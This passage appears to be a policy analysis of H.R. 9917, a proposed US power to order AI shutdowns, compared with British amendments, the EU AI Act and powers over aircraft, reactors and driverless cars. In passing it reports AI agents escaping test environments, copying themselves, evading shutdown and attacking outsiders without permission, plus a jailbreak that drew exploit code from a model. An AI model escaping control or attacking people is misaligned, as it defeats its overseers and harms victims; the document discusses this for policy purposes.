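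Only the company that receives the order has the right to ask for review. A hospital that depended on the model would have no right under the bill to ask the Secretary for an exemption, though it could write to the department or try to sue under general administrative law.

### The penalties

A company that broke the bill's ordinary duties, such as maintaining an off switch or reporting incidents, could face a fine of up to $2 million a day. The maximum rises to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions, which cover the order itself and the duty to preserve records. In setting the amount, the department would consider how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame, its past record, its efforts to comply and whether it admitted the violation.

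The larger fine looks severe next to the smallest companies the bill covers, which would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology. It looks different for the largest:

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would make more each day by leaving it running than it would pay in fines for disobeying. The leading developers earn more than this in total. The fine alone would not determine whether they obeyed, but they would have other reasons to do so, including their reputations and their government contracts. The department also has to hold a hearing before it can impose a fine, and the hearing would take longer than most emergencies last.

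A court order would be a stronger threat. The Secretary may refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief". A judge could then order the company to switch the system off, and executives who ignored the order could be held in contempt. So if a company refused to comply, the government would end up in court anyway, within days or even hours.

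The bill's exception for technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days seems too generous. It is reasonable for a late form or a broken reporting tool, but it applies to the whole bill, so a company whose off switch failed during an emergency could apparently avoid any penalty by repairing it four weeks later. Congress could limit the exception to the bill's ordinary duties.

### What the draft leaves out

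The draft does not specify how sure the Secretary must be. The Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred, whereas NC12 requires "reasonable grounds to believe" and the EU's law refers to substantiated concern. Courts reviewing an American agency usually ask whether it had a rational basis for its decision in the evidence before it, so a pure guess would probably fail, but widely different levels of certainty could pass. When two overlapping monitors both report a problem, the chance that it is real may be only one in twelve. An official could reasonably want to act on those odds if a power grid were at stake, but it would be odd to say the official had determined that an incident "has occurred".

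One solution would be to raise the standard of proof with the severity of the order. The Secretary might need only reasonable suspicion to slow a model or suspend an account for a day, but clear evidence to shut down a model used by millions of people. The draft has a similar requirement of proportionality, but under it the order must be proportionate to the incident rather than to the strength of the evidence.

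An order also lasts until the Secretary withdraws it or a court overturns it, and the draft sets no conditions under which the company may switch the system back on. This gives the government a strong bargaining position, since the company would have to accept the Secretary's terms or win in court to get its product back. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. A similar limit on H.R. 9917 orders would force the department to review the evidence again after the initial panic, when there should be much more of it.

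Finally, the Secretary cannot issue an order before an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer finds in a test that its new model can escape from a sandbox and copy itself, but decides to release it next Tuesday anyway. The test doesn't count as an incident and nothing has happened outside it, so the Secretary has to wait until at least Tuesday. The draft mentions "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident only when it describes the graduated measures that the department should consider requiring companies to be *able* to take. A government lawyer might argue that the rules could also require companies to take them, but that would read a lot of power into a list of things to consider.

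This gap is smaller than it looks, because some of the incidents the bill covers are harmless. The bill therefore allows early action against a system that has had a minor incident, but not against one that has had none, even if everybody expects it to cause a major one.

### Other proposals in Congress and California

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a bill on the oversight of frontier developers. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding openness about risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The bill grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years.

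This matters for emergencies because much of the evidence for a shutdown order would come from reports and audits. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a state that wanted faster or fuller incident reports might be unable to require them, and would be left with the federal rule even if it was weak. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones, "to create a federal floor", but she had not published the revised text by the end of the month. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

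Also on 19 November, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The outline, like Trahan's summary, can show what its sponsors want, but a company or a court would need the legislative text to know who could order what.

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of a shutdown order. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, for example if it fails to report a critical safety incident. State officials issued recommendations on 18 November, but only a new law could give anyone in California the power to stop a model. Such a power would be awkward for a state to hold, because a developer in San Francisco can't easily switch off a model for Californians alone, so the state would in effect be deciding for the whole country.

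### The course of the British bill

Sobel proposed adding NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mostly about ordinary cybersecurity. The House of Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026, and its text appears in the official record of the debate, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Under NC12, ministers could have ordered a shutdown only after making regulations that gave them the power to do so. NC12 says that regulations "may" confer last-resort powers, so a government could have chosen not to make any such regulations. A minister who directed a shutdown under them would have had to report to Parliament and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses, but the direction could have continued without either House's approval.

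The clause makes it an offence to ignore the duties to prepare for a shutdown or the procedures for restarting, but does not expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown direction. Where officials reasonably believe that someone has committed or is about to commit an offence, they could close premises and turn systems off. An affected company could ask the High Court to cancel or vary the requirements, or to order compensation. On a literal reading, this right applies only when officials act because of a suspected offence. A company that obeyed the original direction would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging ministers in court. This looks like an oversight, because it would treat a cooperative company worse than a suspected offender.

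NC12 did not become part of the bill. It had little chance without the government's support. On the same day, MPs rejected a clause about dependence on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

The bill then went to the House of Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised version of the clause with Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, and Baroness Harding, a Conservative. The revised text, published in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would cover any AI system "deployed on a substantial scale", whether or not it was running in a particular data centre. It would place duties on the companies that deploy such systems as well as on data centre operators, and add penalties of up to two years in prison. These changes bring the companies that control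 the models within the clause, at least on paper. However, the extra subsection on penalties shifted the numbering and not all the references were updated, so the right to go to the High Court is, as written, attached to the subsection on prison sentences.

Lord Clement-Jones proposed a second clause, which would let the AI Security Institute set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems, and require a company to suspend or restrict any that did not meet the standards. The institute could use these powers where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to essential services, without waiting for an incident or working out the system's goal. Companies would know the standards in advance. But the institute, which now depends on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to their models, would become a regulator with the power to punish them.

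A third clause, led by Baroness Kidron, goes further and would create a licensing scheme. Some AI products would need the institute's approval before release, and their makers would have to demonstrate that the products could not cross certain "red lines", such as evading shutdown or copying themselves. The scheme is probably unworkable as drafted, because testers cannot prove that a model is incapable of something, however many times they try and fail to make it do it.

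When the government rejected the kill switch in September, it had already proposed a power that might do part of the same job. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that government amendments published on 24 August would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier, restrict the use of its products, or disable or remove those already installed. The sectors include energy, water, transport, health and data centres. The government adapted the power from the law it used to keep equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G networks.

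This power is aimed at untrustworthy suppliers rather than runaway software, and the minister would need national security grounds to use it. But it applies to the organisation using a product, which is nearly always in Britain, so a minister could arguably order every water company that used a faulty foreign AI agent to disable it. It also has fewer safeguards than NC12. Ministers would have to announce that they had given a direction and to whom, but they would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy, and they could forbid the recipient to discuss the direction. Secrecy makes some sense if the supplier is a hostile state's front company, but very little if it is a developer whose engineers could help to fix the fault.

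The government went further on 12 October, when it announced a package of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The package included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). A week later the government proposed a new clause for the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as helping the government find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Regulations would set out the details after the government had consulted the industry.

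*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world and give ministers very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. The government's preference for this over a switch is understandable, because the hardest part of the summer's incidents was finding out what had happened, and inspections would help with that. The power would be difficult to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Britain, although most large developers have offices in London and would not want to lose British customers. The clause is somewhat at odds with the government's reason for rejecting the switch, which was that dangerous models run abroad. If ministers expect foreign companies to admit British inspectors, they could presumably also expect them to comply with a British request to suspend an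 account.

The rest of the bill would improve the supply of information during an emergency. Regulated organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Qualifying incidents include significant breaches that have not yet disrupted a service. However, the duty would mainly cover operators of essential services, data centres and certain digital and IT service providers. Baroness Kidron proposed adding AI products to the list to find out whether the government thought they were already on it.

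Some peers think the bill is too weak. On 16 November, the Lords' National Resilience Committee said that the government "appears complacent" and urged it to regulate more organisations (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, Business Quarter reports. Both Houses must agree on the text before the bill can become law. Even then, the October clause would have little effect until ministers had consulted on the regulations and made them, so Britain will probably begin 2027 with the Civil Contingencies Act as its main emergency power over AI.

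### The powers side by side

The table leaves out China's emergency plan, which is not a power to give orders, and the British government's own amendments on suppliers and inspection.

| Power | Who decides | On what finding | What may be ordered | For how long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls (in force) | Commerce Department | A transfer threatens national security or foreign policy | No transfer without a licence | Until the department lifts the control | Mainly the department, with little role for courts |
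| Defense Production Act (in force) | President | National defence requires it | Priority for defence contracts, reallocation of chips or services | Until the president withdraws the order | Courts |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (in force) | President | An unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | A block on transactions and property with a foreign interest | One year, renewable by the president | Courts; Congress can end the emergency, subject to a veto |
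| Civil Contingencies Act (in force) | Senior ministers, normally through the Crown | An emergency has occurred or is about to, and other law is inadequate | Almost anything proportionate, including closing premises | 30 days, or about a week without Parliament's approval | Parliament and the courts |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate, usually after an evaluation | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | No fixed limit | EU courts |
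| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident "has occurred" | Any proportionate action, up to shutdown | No fixed limit | The Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| NC12 (not adopted) | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Shutdown of a data centre or AI system | No fixed limit, with conditions for restarting | Courts; Parliament debates but does not approve |
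| Lord Clement-Jones's clause on the AI Security Institute (proposed) | The institute | A frontier system poses a material risk to essential services and fails safety standards | Remedial action, including suspension | Left to regulations | An appeal procedure, left to regulations |

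## The case for giving a security agency the power

Supporters of H.R. 9917 have not set out their full case in one place, but their statements fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. A loss of control could do grave harm within hours or days.
2. Developers will not always stop it in time if the decision is theirs alone.
3. Asking a company to stop is too uncertain, and going to court is too slow.
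4. A security agency is the right body to give the order.

Someone who accepts only the first premise could require companies to keep an off switch and let them decide when to use it. Supporters cite a survey by the AI Policy Institute that, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, found that 86% of American voters wanted the law to guarantee a shutdown capability. This shows support only for requiring companies to have the switch, and voters might feel differently about letting the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use it.

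### How much harm, and how fast

When the bill came out, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that frontier systems would soon be able to run cyberattacks "at machine speed". Four months later, the AI Security Institute published some of the best evidence for this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive research. The institute (AISI) built it with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had experts review its security, and did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face breach, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. In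 April, the best model had only got through a smaller, weakly defended network in which AISI had planted a route.

Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would still win twelve times in a row about once in twenty tries:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

Even 78% would be alarming. How far the result applies to other networks is more uncertain. Zero Energy is smaller than most companies' networks, and it had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no passwords. Still, AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing the test shows what the models can do on this network but not the upper limit of their abilities.

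The test also does not prove the central claim about loss of control. The models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, attacked because AISI told them to, so they were under control throughout. The result shows how much damage a model might be able to do if it slipped out of control. However, Zero Energy did not include the machinery that runs a power station or a water plant, which an intruder would have to reach from the office network. The incidents of the summer provide evidence that models sometimes attack people without permission, but the harm was limited. Nobody has yet seen an AI system do grave harm while out of its developer's control.

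Some security specialists at the Black Hat conference in August said the summer's incidents were nothing new, because agents had left their test environments before, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). They were surprised that the AI companies had lacked the controls to see it happening. If they are right, better engineering would prevent much of the danger. The National Cyber Security Centre also focused on defence, and responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organisations to reassess their resilience now, as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Stronger defences help whether an agent is out of control or working for a criminal.

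Waiting to legislate is risky because AI models are improving faster than Congress usually works. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the first Astra model to try it succeeded. Congress can also repeal or narrow a power that turns out to be unnecessary, but it could hardly write a careful one during an attack. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, instead thinks Congress should understand the subject better before it legislates. He blocked John Kennedy's bill in September, and *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) argued that he was right to.

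Speed is a more awkward point for the bill's supporters, because an attack can be too fast for a government order as well as for a court. Suppose a developer calls DHS an hour after the first alarm, officials take two hours to confirm the facts, and the Secretary needs one more to consult colleagues and issue the order. Against an attack as fast as AISI's quickest run, this leaves:

5 h 18 min − 4 h = 1 h 18 min

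That assumes the alarm sounded as soon as the attack began. If it sounded two hours in, the intruder would be inside the network before the order arrived. An order could still limit what the intruder did next, which often causes most of the harm. But only automatic controls will help against harm that takes minutes, and there is time to go to a judge if harm builds up over weeks. The case for an emergency power therefore rests on events that last from several hours to several days, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted two and a half days.

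### Why a developer might carry on

A developer that leaves a dangerous model running keeps all the revenue but pays for only part of the damage. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year from a model that it suspects may be about to cause $5 billion of damage. It expects lawsuits and lost reputation to cost it a fifth of any damage. It could take the model offline for three days to check.

Revenue lost in three days: $10 billion × 3 ÷ 365 ≈ $82 million

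Developer's share of the damage: $5 billion × 20% = $1 billion

Chance of damage at which stopping pays for the developer: $82 million ÷ $1 billion ≈ 8%

Chance at which stopping pays if all the damage counts: $82 million ÷ $5 billion ≈ 1.6%

If the chance of damage is 5%, the developer saves money by carrying on, even though the expected damage to everyone is $250 million, about three times the lost revenue. Competition strengthens the developer's incentive to carry on. If it also expects to lose $500 million of business to rivals during the three days, stopping saves it money only when the chance of damage is above about 58%.

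This calculation leaves out the customers who need the model. If the risk is 5% and three days without the model would cost them more than $168 million, keeping it running is the better choice overall. The developer also bears only part of that loss, so its incentives could lead it to shut the model down either too readily or not readily enough.

The figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer's judgement is least reliable when it has only a suspicion, because its interests then differ most from the public's. Once the developer knows that its model is attacking a hospital, the chance of damage is close to 100% and it has strong reason to stop. Yet H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to find that an incident *has occurred*, so the power would mostly apply when the developer already wants to stop. The main exception is a minor covered incident, which officials could act on while the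 developer was still deciding whether stopping was worth the lost revenue.

The record of 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. In the known incidents, no company refused to stop its agents after learning that they were attacking outsiders. OpenAI's worst decision was to restart its tests after a crash without understanding the cause, when it had only hints of a serious problem.

OpenAI was more cautious about Astra. In August, before releasing the model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its own scale of hacking ability. Axios reports that it slowed the release as a result. According to Thesis9, OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it does rate as Critical, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want fewer restrictions. This shows that a leading company will accept some delay for safety, but withdrawing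 a model after customers have come to rely on it would be much harder.

House Republican leaders think AI companies should be responsible for safety. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, describes two television interviews in September in which Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development, warned about competition from China and said that companies had a duty to make their products safe. David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach, told Anthropic's Dario Amodei to "go ahead", since companies like his were the frontier. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) suggests that some of the companies disagree. A chief executive who fears losing customers by stopping alone might well prefer a rule that also binds rivals. A shutdown order aimed at one company would not address that fear, because its rivals could keep selling.

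A company that wanted to shut down a model might still welcome a government order to do so, since many commercial contracts excuse a supplier from liability when a government order prevents it from delivering. But Congress could provide most of this benefit without giving anyone the power to compel a shutdown, by protecting companies from customers' lawsuits when they shut down a model in good faith.

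Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that control is good for business. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in support of the bill, predicting that developers able to monitor and stop their agents would win customers from those that could not. If he is right, companies would build off switches without a law. The best reply is that customers can't easily tell whether a switch works as advertised. That is a good reason to inspect the switches, but it does not show that the government should be able to use them.

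Supporters also point out that a developer may not know what its model is doing, as OpenAI found in July. But the government usually knows even less. A company's ignorance is a reason for better monitoring and faster reporting. It supports an emergency power only when officials have learned something the company has not, for example from a victim or an intelligence agency.

### A telephone call or a judge

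The simplest alternative to ordering a company to act is to ask it. The American government already relies on such cooperation. In June, President Trump asked developers to let officials assess their models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before release, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The framework is voluntary and mainly concerns new models, so it would not help much with a model that went wrong six months after release.

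A request to the developer would probably be enough in most emergencies, since large developers want government contracts and don't want to be responsible for a disaster. But a request fails when the company disputes the facts or thinks the remedy is excessive. Officials then have to look for some other law, as they did in June, when export controls on two of Anthropic's models cut off every user. The supporters' best argument may be that the government has already shown it will find a way to shut a model down, and a law written for the purpose could let it suspend one account instead. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

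Courts can act quickly in an emergency. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. In April 2011, a judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department take over the servers behind Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and command those computers to stop running the malicious software.

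The government would have difficulty finding a legal claim to bring. In the Coreflood case, it could point to people who were committing fraud and intercepting communications. If a model does harm that no person intended, perhaps nobody has broken a law that lets the government ask for an injunction. The harm may also fall on strangers who could sue the developer themselves, but would first need to work out whose model it was.

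Congress could fill this gap without giving a minister or an agency the power to act alone. It could let the Attorney General ask a judge for an immediate order when an AI system is likely to do serious harm. H.R. 9917 lets the Attorney General sue over a violation that is "about to occur", but only a violation of the bill's own rules. An AI agent's attack on a water company would not break those rules if the agent's developer had a working off switch and reported on time.

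A judge might still be unsure what to do with a technical affidavit in the middle of the night, and could refuse an order that turned out to be necessary. But the official who would otherwise decide might not understand it any better. The premise shows that the government now lacks a clear legal way to act in the hardest cases, though it doesn't show that the government has to bypass the courts.

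### Aircraft, reactors and driverless cars

Lieu has compared his bill, H.R. 9917, to crash testing for cars, telling CNBC in August that it would not slow companies down as they build their models. The comparison is poor because manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them, and the bill would not require any test before release. The bill is more like a power to stop a dangerous machine that is already in use.

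| Power | What must be true before officials act | Review |
|---|---|---|
| The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft | There is an emergency affecting air safety | A federal appeals court, if someone petitions within 60 days |
| The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue an immediately effective order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or a violation was wilful | A hearing, plus a separate motion to lift the immediate effect |
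| California can suspend or restrict a driverless-car permit | Public safety requires it | A hearing afterwards, then the state courts |

All three let officials act before they have to defend the decision, so H.R. 9917 would have precedent in American law. But each depends on conditions that AI does not yet meet.

When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it had evidence from the wreckage and satellite data showing that the two crashed aircraft had flown in similar ways. Boeing controlled neither source, whereas the evidence about a rogue agent is mostly on its developer's computers. Airlines also had other aircraft to fly, and a grounded plane stays on the ground. Even with these advantages, the FAA was slow. The day before its order, it said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, although China had already grounded it and the European Union did so that day. Technical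 experts and a clear legal power do not guarantee that an agency will use the power early.

Nuclear regulators have acted before any accident. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The station stayed closed for about two years. A plant's operator can ask for the immediate effect of such an order to be lifted on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The evidence needed to keep the order in immediate effect is close to what police need for an arrest. H.R. 9917 has no similar standard, and Congress could borrow this one almost word for word.

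The comparison fails because reactors have oversight and backup that AI systems lack. The commission licenses every reactor and keeps inspectors at each working plant, so it usually knows a reactor well by the time it has to close it. Electricity grids hold spare capacity in case a large plant fails suddenly, but hospitals have no comparable reserve of AI. An AI system, unlike a reactor, could also be copied to another country in 13 minutes.

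California's action against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is more like an AI shutdown because the same software drives every car. On 11 November 2026, the state barred the company's cars from freeways, but not from city streets, after several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic.

Two features of that order would suit AI. The state acted on dangerous behaviour without waiting for a death, and it restricted the cars only where they had failed.

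However, a taxi driving into a building site is much easier to notice than an AI agent altering a log file. California had also issued Waymo's permit, so it knew which company to call and could take the permit away. Passengers who can't take a driverless taxi can take an ordinary one, but if driverless cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, the switch will cause some injuries. Officials who shut down a model that checks prescriptions would face the same kind of trade-off.

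None of these powers belongs to a security agency. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, the nuclear commission is an independent civil regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues the state's driverless-car permits. The comparisons support emergency orders in general, but they are evidence against choosing DHS to issue them.

### What a security agency would bring

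Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's American operation, says the government must be able to shut down AI systems "when they threaten national security". If the threat is to national security, a security agency is the natural place for the power. DHS and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, have three practical advantages over most civil regulators.

CISA has staff on duty day and night to receive reports of cyberattacks. A regulator that works office hours would have been closed for most of the AISI incident, which ran from a Saturday to a Tuesday morning. CISA has also issued urgent technical orders, although only inside the government. On Sunday 13 December 2020, it told civilian federal agencies to disconnect SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product that Russian hackers had corrupted, and to report back by noon the next day.

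A security agency's staff can also receive classified intelligence. Spies might learn that a foreign service had stolen a model's weights, or notice the same unexplained intruder in several countries, before the developer knew anything was wrong. The government has the best claim to overrule a company in such cases, because it knows more than the company does.

CISA already works with the owners of critical infrastructure. Before the Secretary shut down a model, CISA could ask which of them depended on it. It could also warn them to disconnect a faulty agent while the developer was still looking for the cause, and that warning might be more useful than the shutdown order.

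DHS has a comparable power over private companies. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of the department, can issue immediate security directives, which lapse after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies them. It used this power on pipeline companies in 2021, after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers and the company shut down the main fuel line to the East Coast. The companies complained that the second directive prescribed measures that didn't suit their equipment, and a year later the TSA rewrote it to give them more choice over how to meet its aims. The episode shows that a security agency can act quickly against private firms, but also that it can get the engineering wrong when it knows less about an industry than the companies in it do.

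CISA would start from a weaker position on AI. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or been fired since President Trump took office. That implies a little over 2,000 remained. The agency planned to hire about 300 people, while the administration's budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions. The two plans are hard to reconcile, although some of the positions to be eliminated may be vacant. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reports that about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for clearance by September.

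CISA had also lacked a confirmed director since the end of the Biden administration, and it was on its second acting director of the year. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to act through the director, whether confirmed or acting. Officials and companies had told one senator that CISA had become less responsive, which matters because its main advantage is supposed to be that it can be reached at any time. The Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, has said that the department has a plan to rebuild CISA within a year. Congress could delay the emergency power until CISA has a confirmed director and a team able to examine frontier models.

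Secrecy is a more lasting problem because hiring cannot solve it. A company that receives an order based on classified intelligence may not be able to see the evidence, let alone show that it is wrong. H.R. 9917 would also exempt the non-public information that companies submit from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. The exemption would encourage companies to be frank with DHS, but outside researchers, and perhaps other operators of the same model, would know less about what went wrong.

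Foreign customers may distrust the arrangement too. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to a Reuters report cited in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A German hospital might accept that an American safety regulator had found a fault in a model, but it would have more reason to suspect politics if the order came from the department that also runs America's border controls.

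### A regulator, an institute or a judge

A civil regulator for AI would know the systems better if it dealt with them every day. It could inspect off switches, read incident reports and learn how each company's servers worked long before it had to give an order. The United States has no such regulator, and creating one would take years and require broader political agreement than H.R. 9917 does. Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they oversee. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. A new AI agency would have to recruit many of its experts from a handful of developers and might later lose them to the same companies.

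A technical institute could establish the facts and leave the decision to someone else. Britain's AISI has the right kind of knowledge, as the Zero Energy test shows. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests frontier models. Congress could require the centre to certify in writing that the evidence pointed to a dangerous model rather than a fault such as a broken monitor. This would make a mistaken order less likely and give a court a record to examine.

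But neither body is an emergency service, and both depend on developers' goodwill for much of their access. A company might share less with testers whose certificate could be used to shut down its main product. An institute that already knew the model might give a useful opinion in a few hours, but a full investigation would take weeks, so the law would have to allow a provisional certificate, with a full one to follow.

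A judge on call would be the most independent reviewer of the agency's emergency orders. Under American intelligence law, the Attorney General can approve emergency surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the surveillance has to stop if the judge refuses. With the same arrangement for AI, the Secretary could act immediately to stop an attack but would have to persuade a judge within a week.

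Judicial approval is a weaker safeguard when judges know only what the applicants tell them. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four surveillance applications concerning Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign, all of which judges had approved. But an AI company, unlike a person under surveillance, would know that it was under an order, so the judge could hear its side.

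These bodies are good at different parts of the job, so Congress doesn't have to choose only one. CISA could receive the first report, warn the owners of critical infrastructure and advise the Secretary of Homeland Security on a short order limited to stopping the immediate harm. The centre would then give its opinion on what the model had done, and a judge would decide whether the order should continue. If CISA's staffing does not recover, the same law could give the power to issue the short order to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department already includes the centre, and leave CISA only to receive reports.

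## Mistaken orders, abuse and the safeguards against them

An official can wrongly order a shutdown by misreading the evidence or by pursuing a goal other than safety, such as punishing a critic. Better evidence and more expertise make honest mistakes rarer, but they do much less to prevent misuse, because an official acting in bad faith can ignore the experts or pick the ones who agree.

### When an order is worth its cost

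An order is worth its cost when

p × e × L > C

where p is the chance that the event is real, e is the share of the harm that the order would prevent, L is the harm if nobody does anything, and C is the cost of the order, including the harm to customers who lose the model. Suppose an order would cost $1 billion and prevent half of a $100 billion loss:

p > $1 billion ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 2%

An official who acted whenever the chance of a loss of control was just above 2% would be wrong about 49 times in 50, yet the orders would still do about as much good as harm overall. A mistaken order is therefore not proof that anyone behaved badly.

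The result depends heavily on e, the share of the harm that the order would prevent. If copies of the system are already running elsewhere and e is only 1%, p would have to exceed 100%, so no evidence could justify the order.

The harder number is L, because there is no past disaster to base it on. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold moves like this:

| Harm if nobody acts | Chance needed to justify the order |
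|---|---|
| $10 billion | 20% |
| $100 billion | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| $10 trillion | 0.02% |
| $550 trillion, the top of Apollo's scale | 0.0004% |

In the earlier example of a company's monitor, a single alarm had about a 0.1% chance of being real. At $10 trillion, that chance would be enough to justify shutting the model down. The monitor raised about 100 false alarms a day, so the model would hardly ever run.

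An official doesn't have to believe that the harm would be so large. Suppose she thinks it would probably be $10 billion but allows a 1% chance that it would be $100 trillion. The average is then about $1 trillion, and the threshold is 0.2%. If she lowers the 1% to 0.01%, the average falls to about $20 billion and the threshold rises to 10%. Nobody can show whether 1% or 0.01% is the better guess, so she can justify almost any order by choosing the higher one.

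Catastrophes are the main reason for having the power, so ignoring them would be a poor solution. A better one would make the official explain how this particular incident could lead to the harm she fears, and compare the order with milder ones. Suppose p is 5% and suspending a single account would prevent 40% of the harm for $1 million.

Net benefit of a full shutdown: 5% × 50% × $100 billion − $1 billion = $1.5 billion

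Net benefit of suspending the account: 5% × 40% × $100 billion − $1 million ≈ $2 billion

The shutdown passes the test, but the suspension is better, and remains better until p reaches about 10%.

The official could also wait. If two hours of checking would settle whether the event was real, and the delay would reduce the share of harm prevented from 50% to 45%, then waiting is worth 5% × ($45 billion − $1 billion) = $2.2 billion, which is more than either immediate order. In a faster attack, the same delay might eliminate most of the benefit, so the official also has to estimate how quickly the harm is growing.

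### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order against Anthropic in June 2026 is the best evidence of how the American government behaves when it wants a model withdrawn quickly, although it had nothing to do with loss of control. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

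Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), administration officials tried for hours on Friday 12 June to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but failed. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details.

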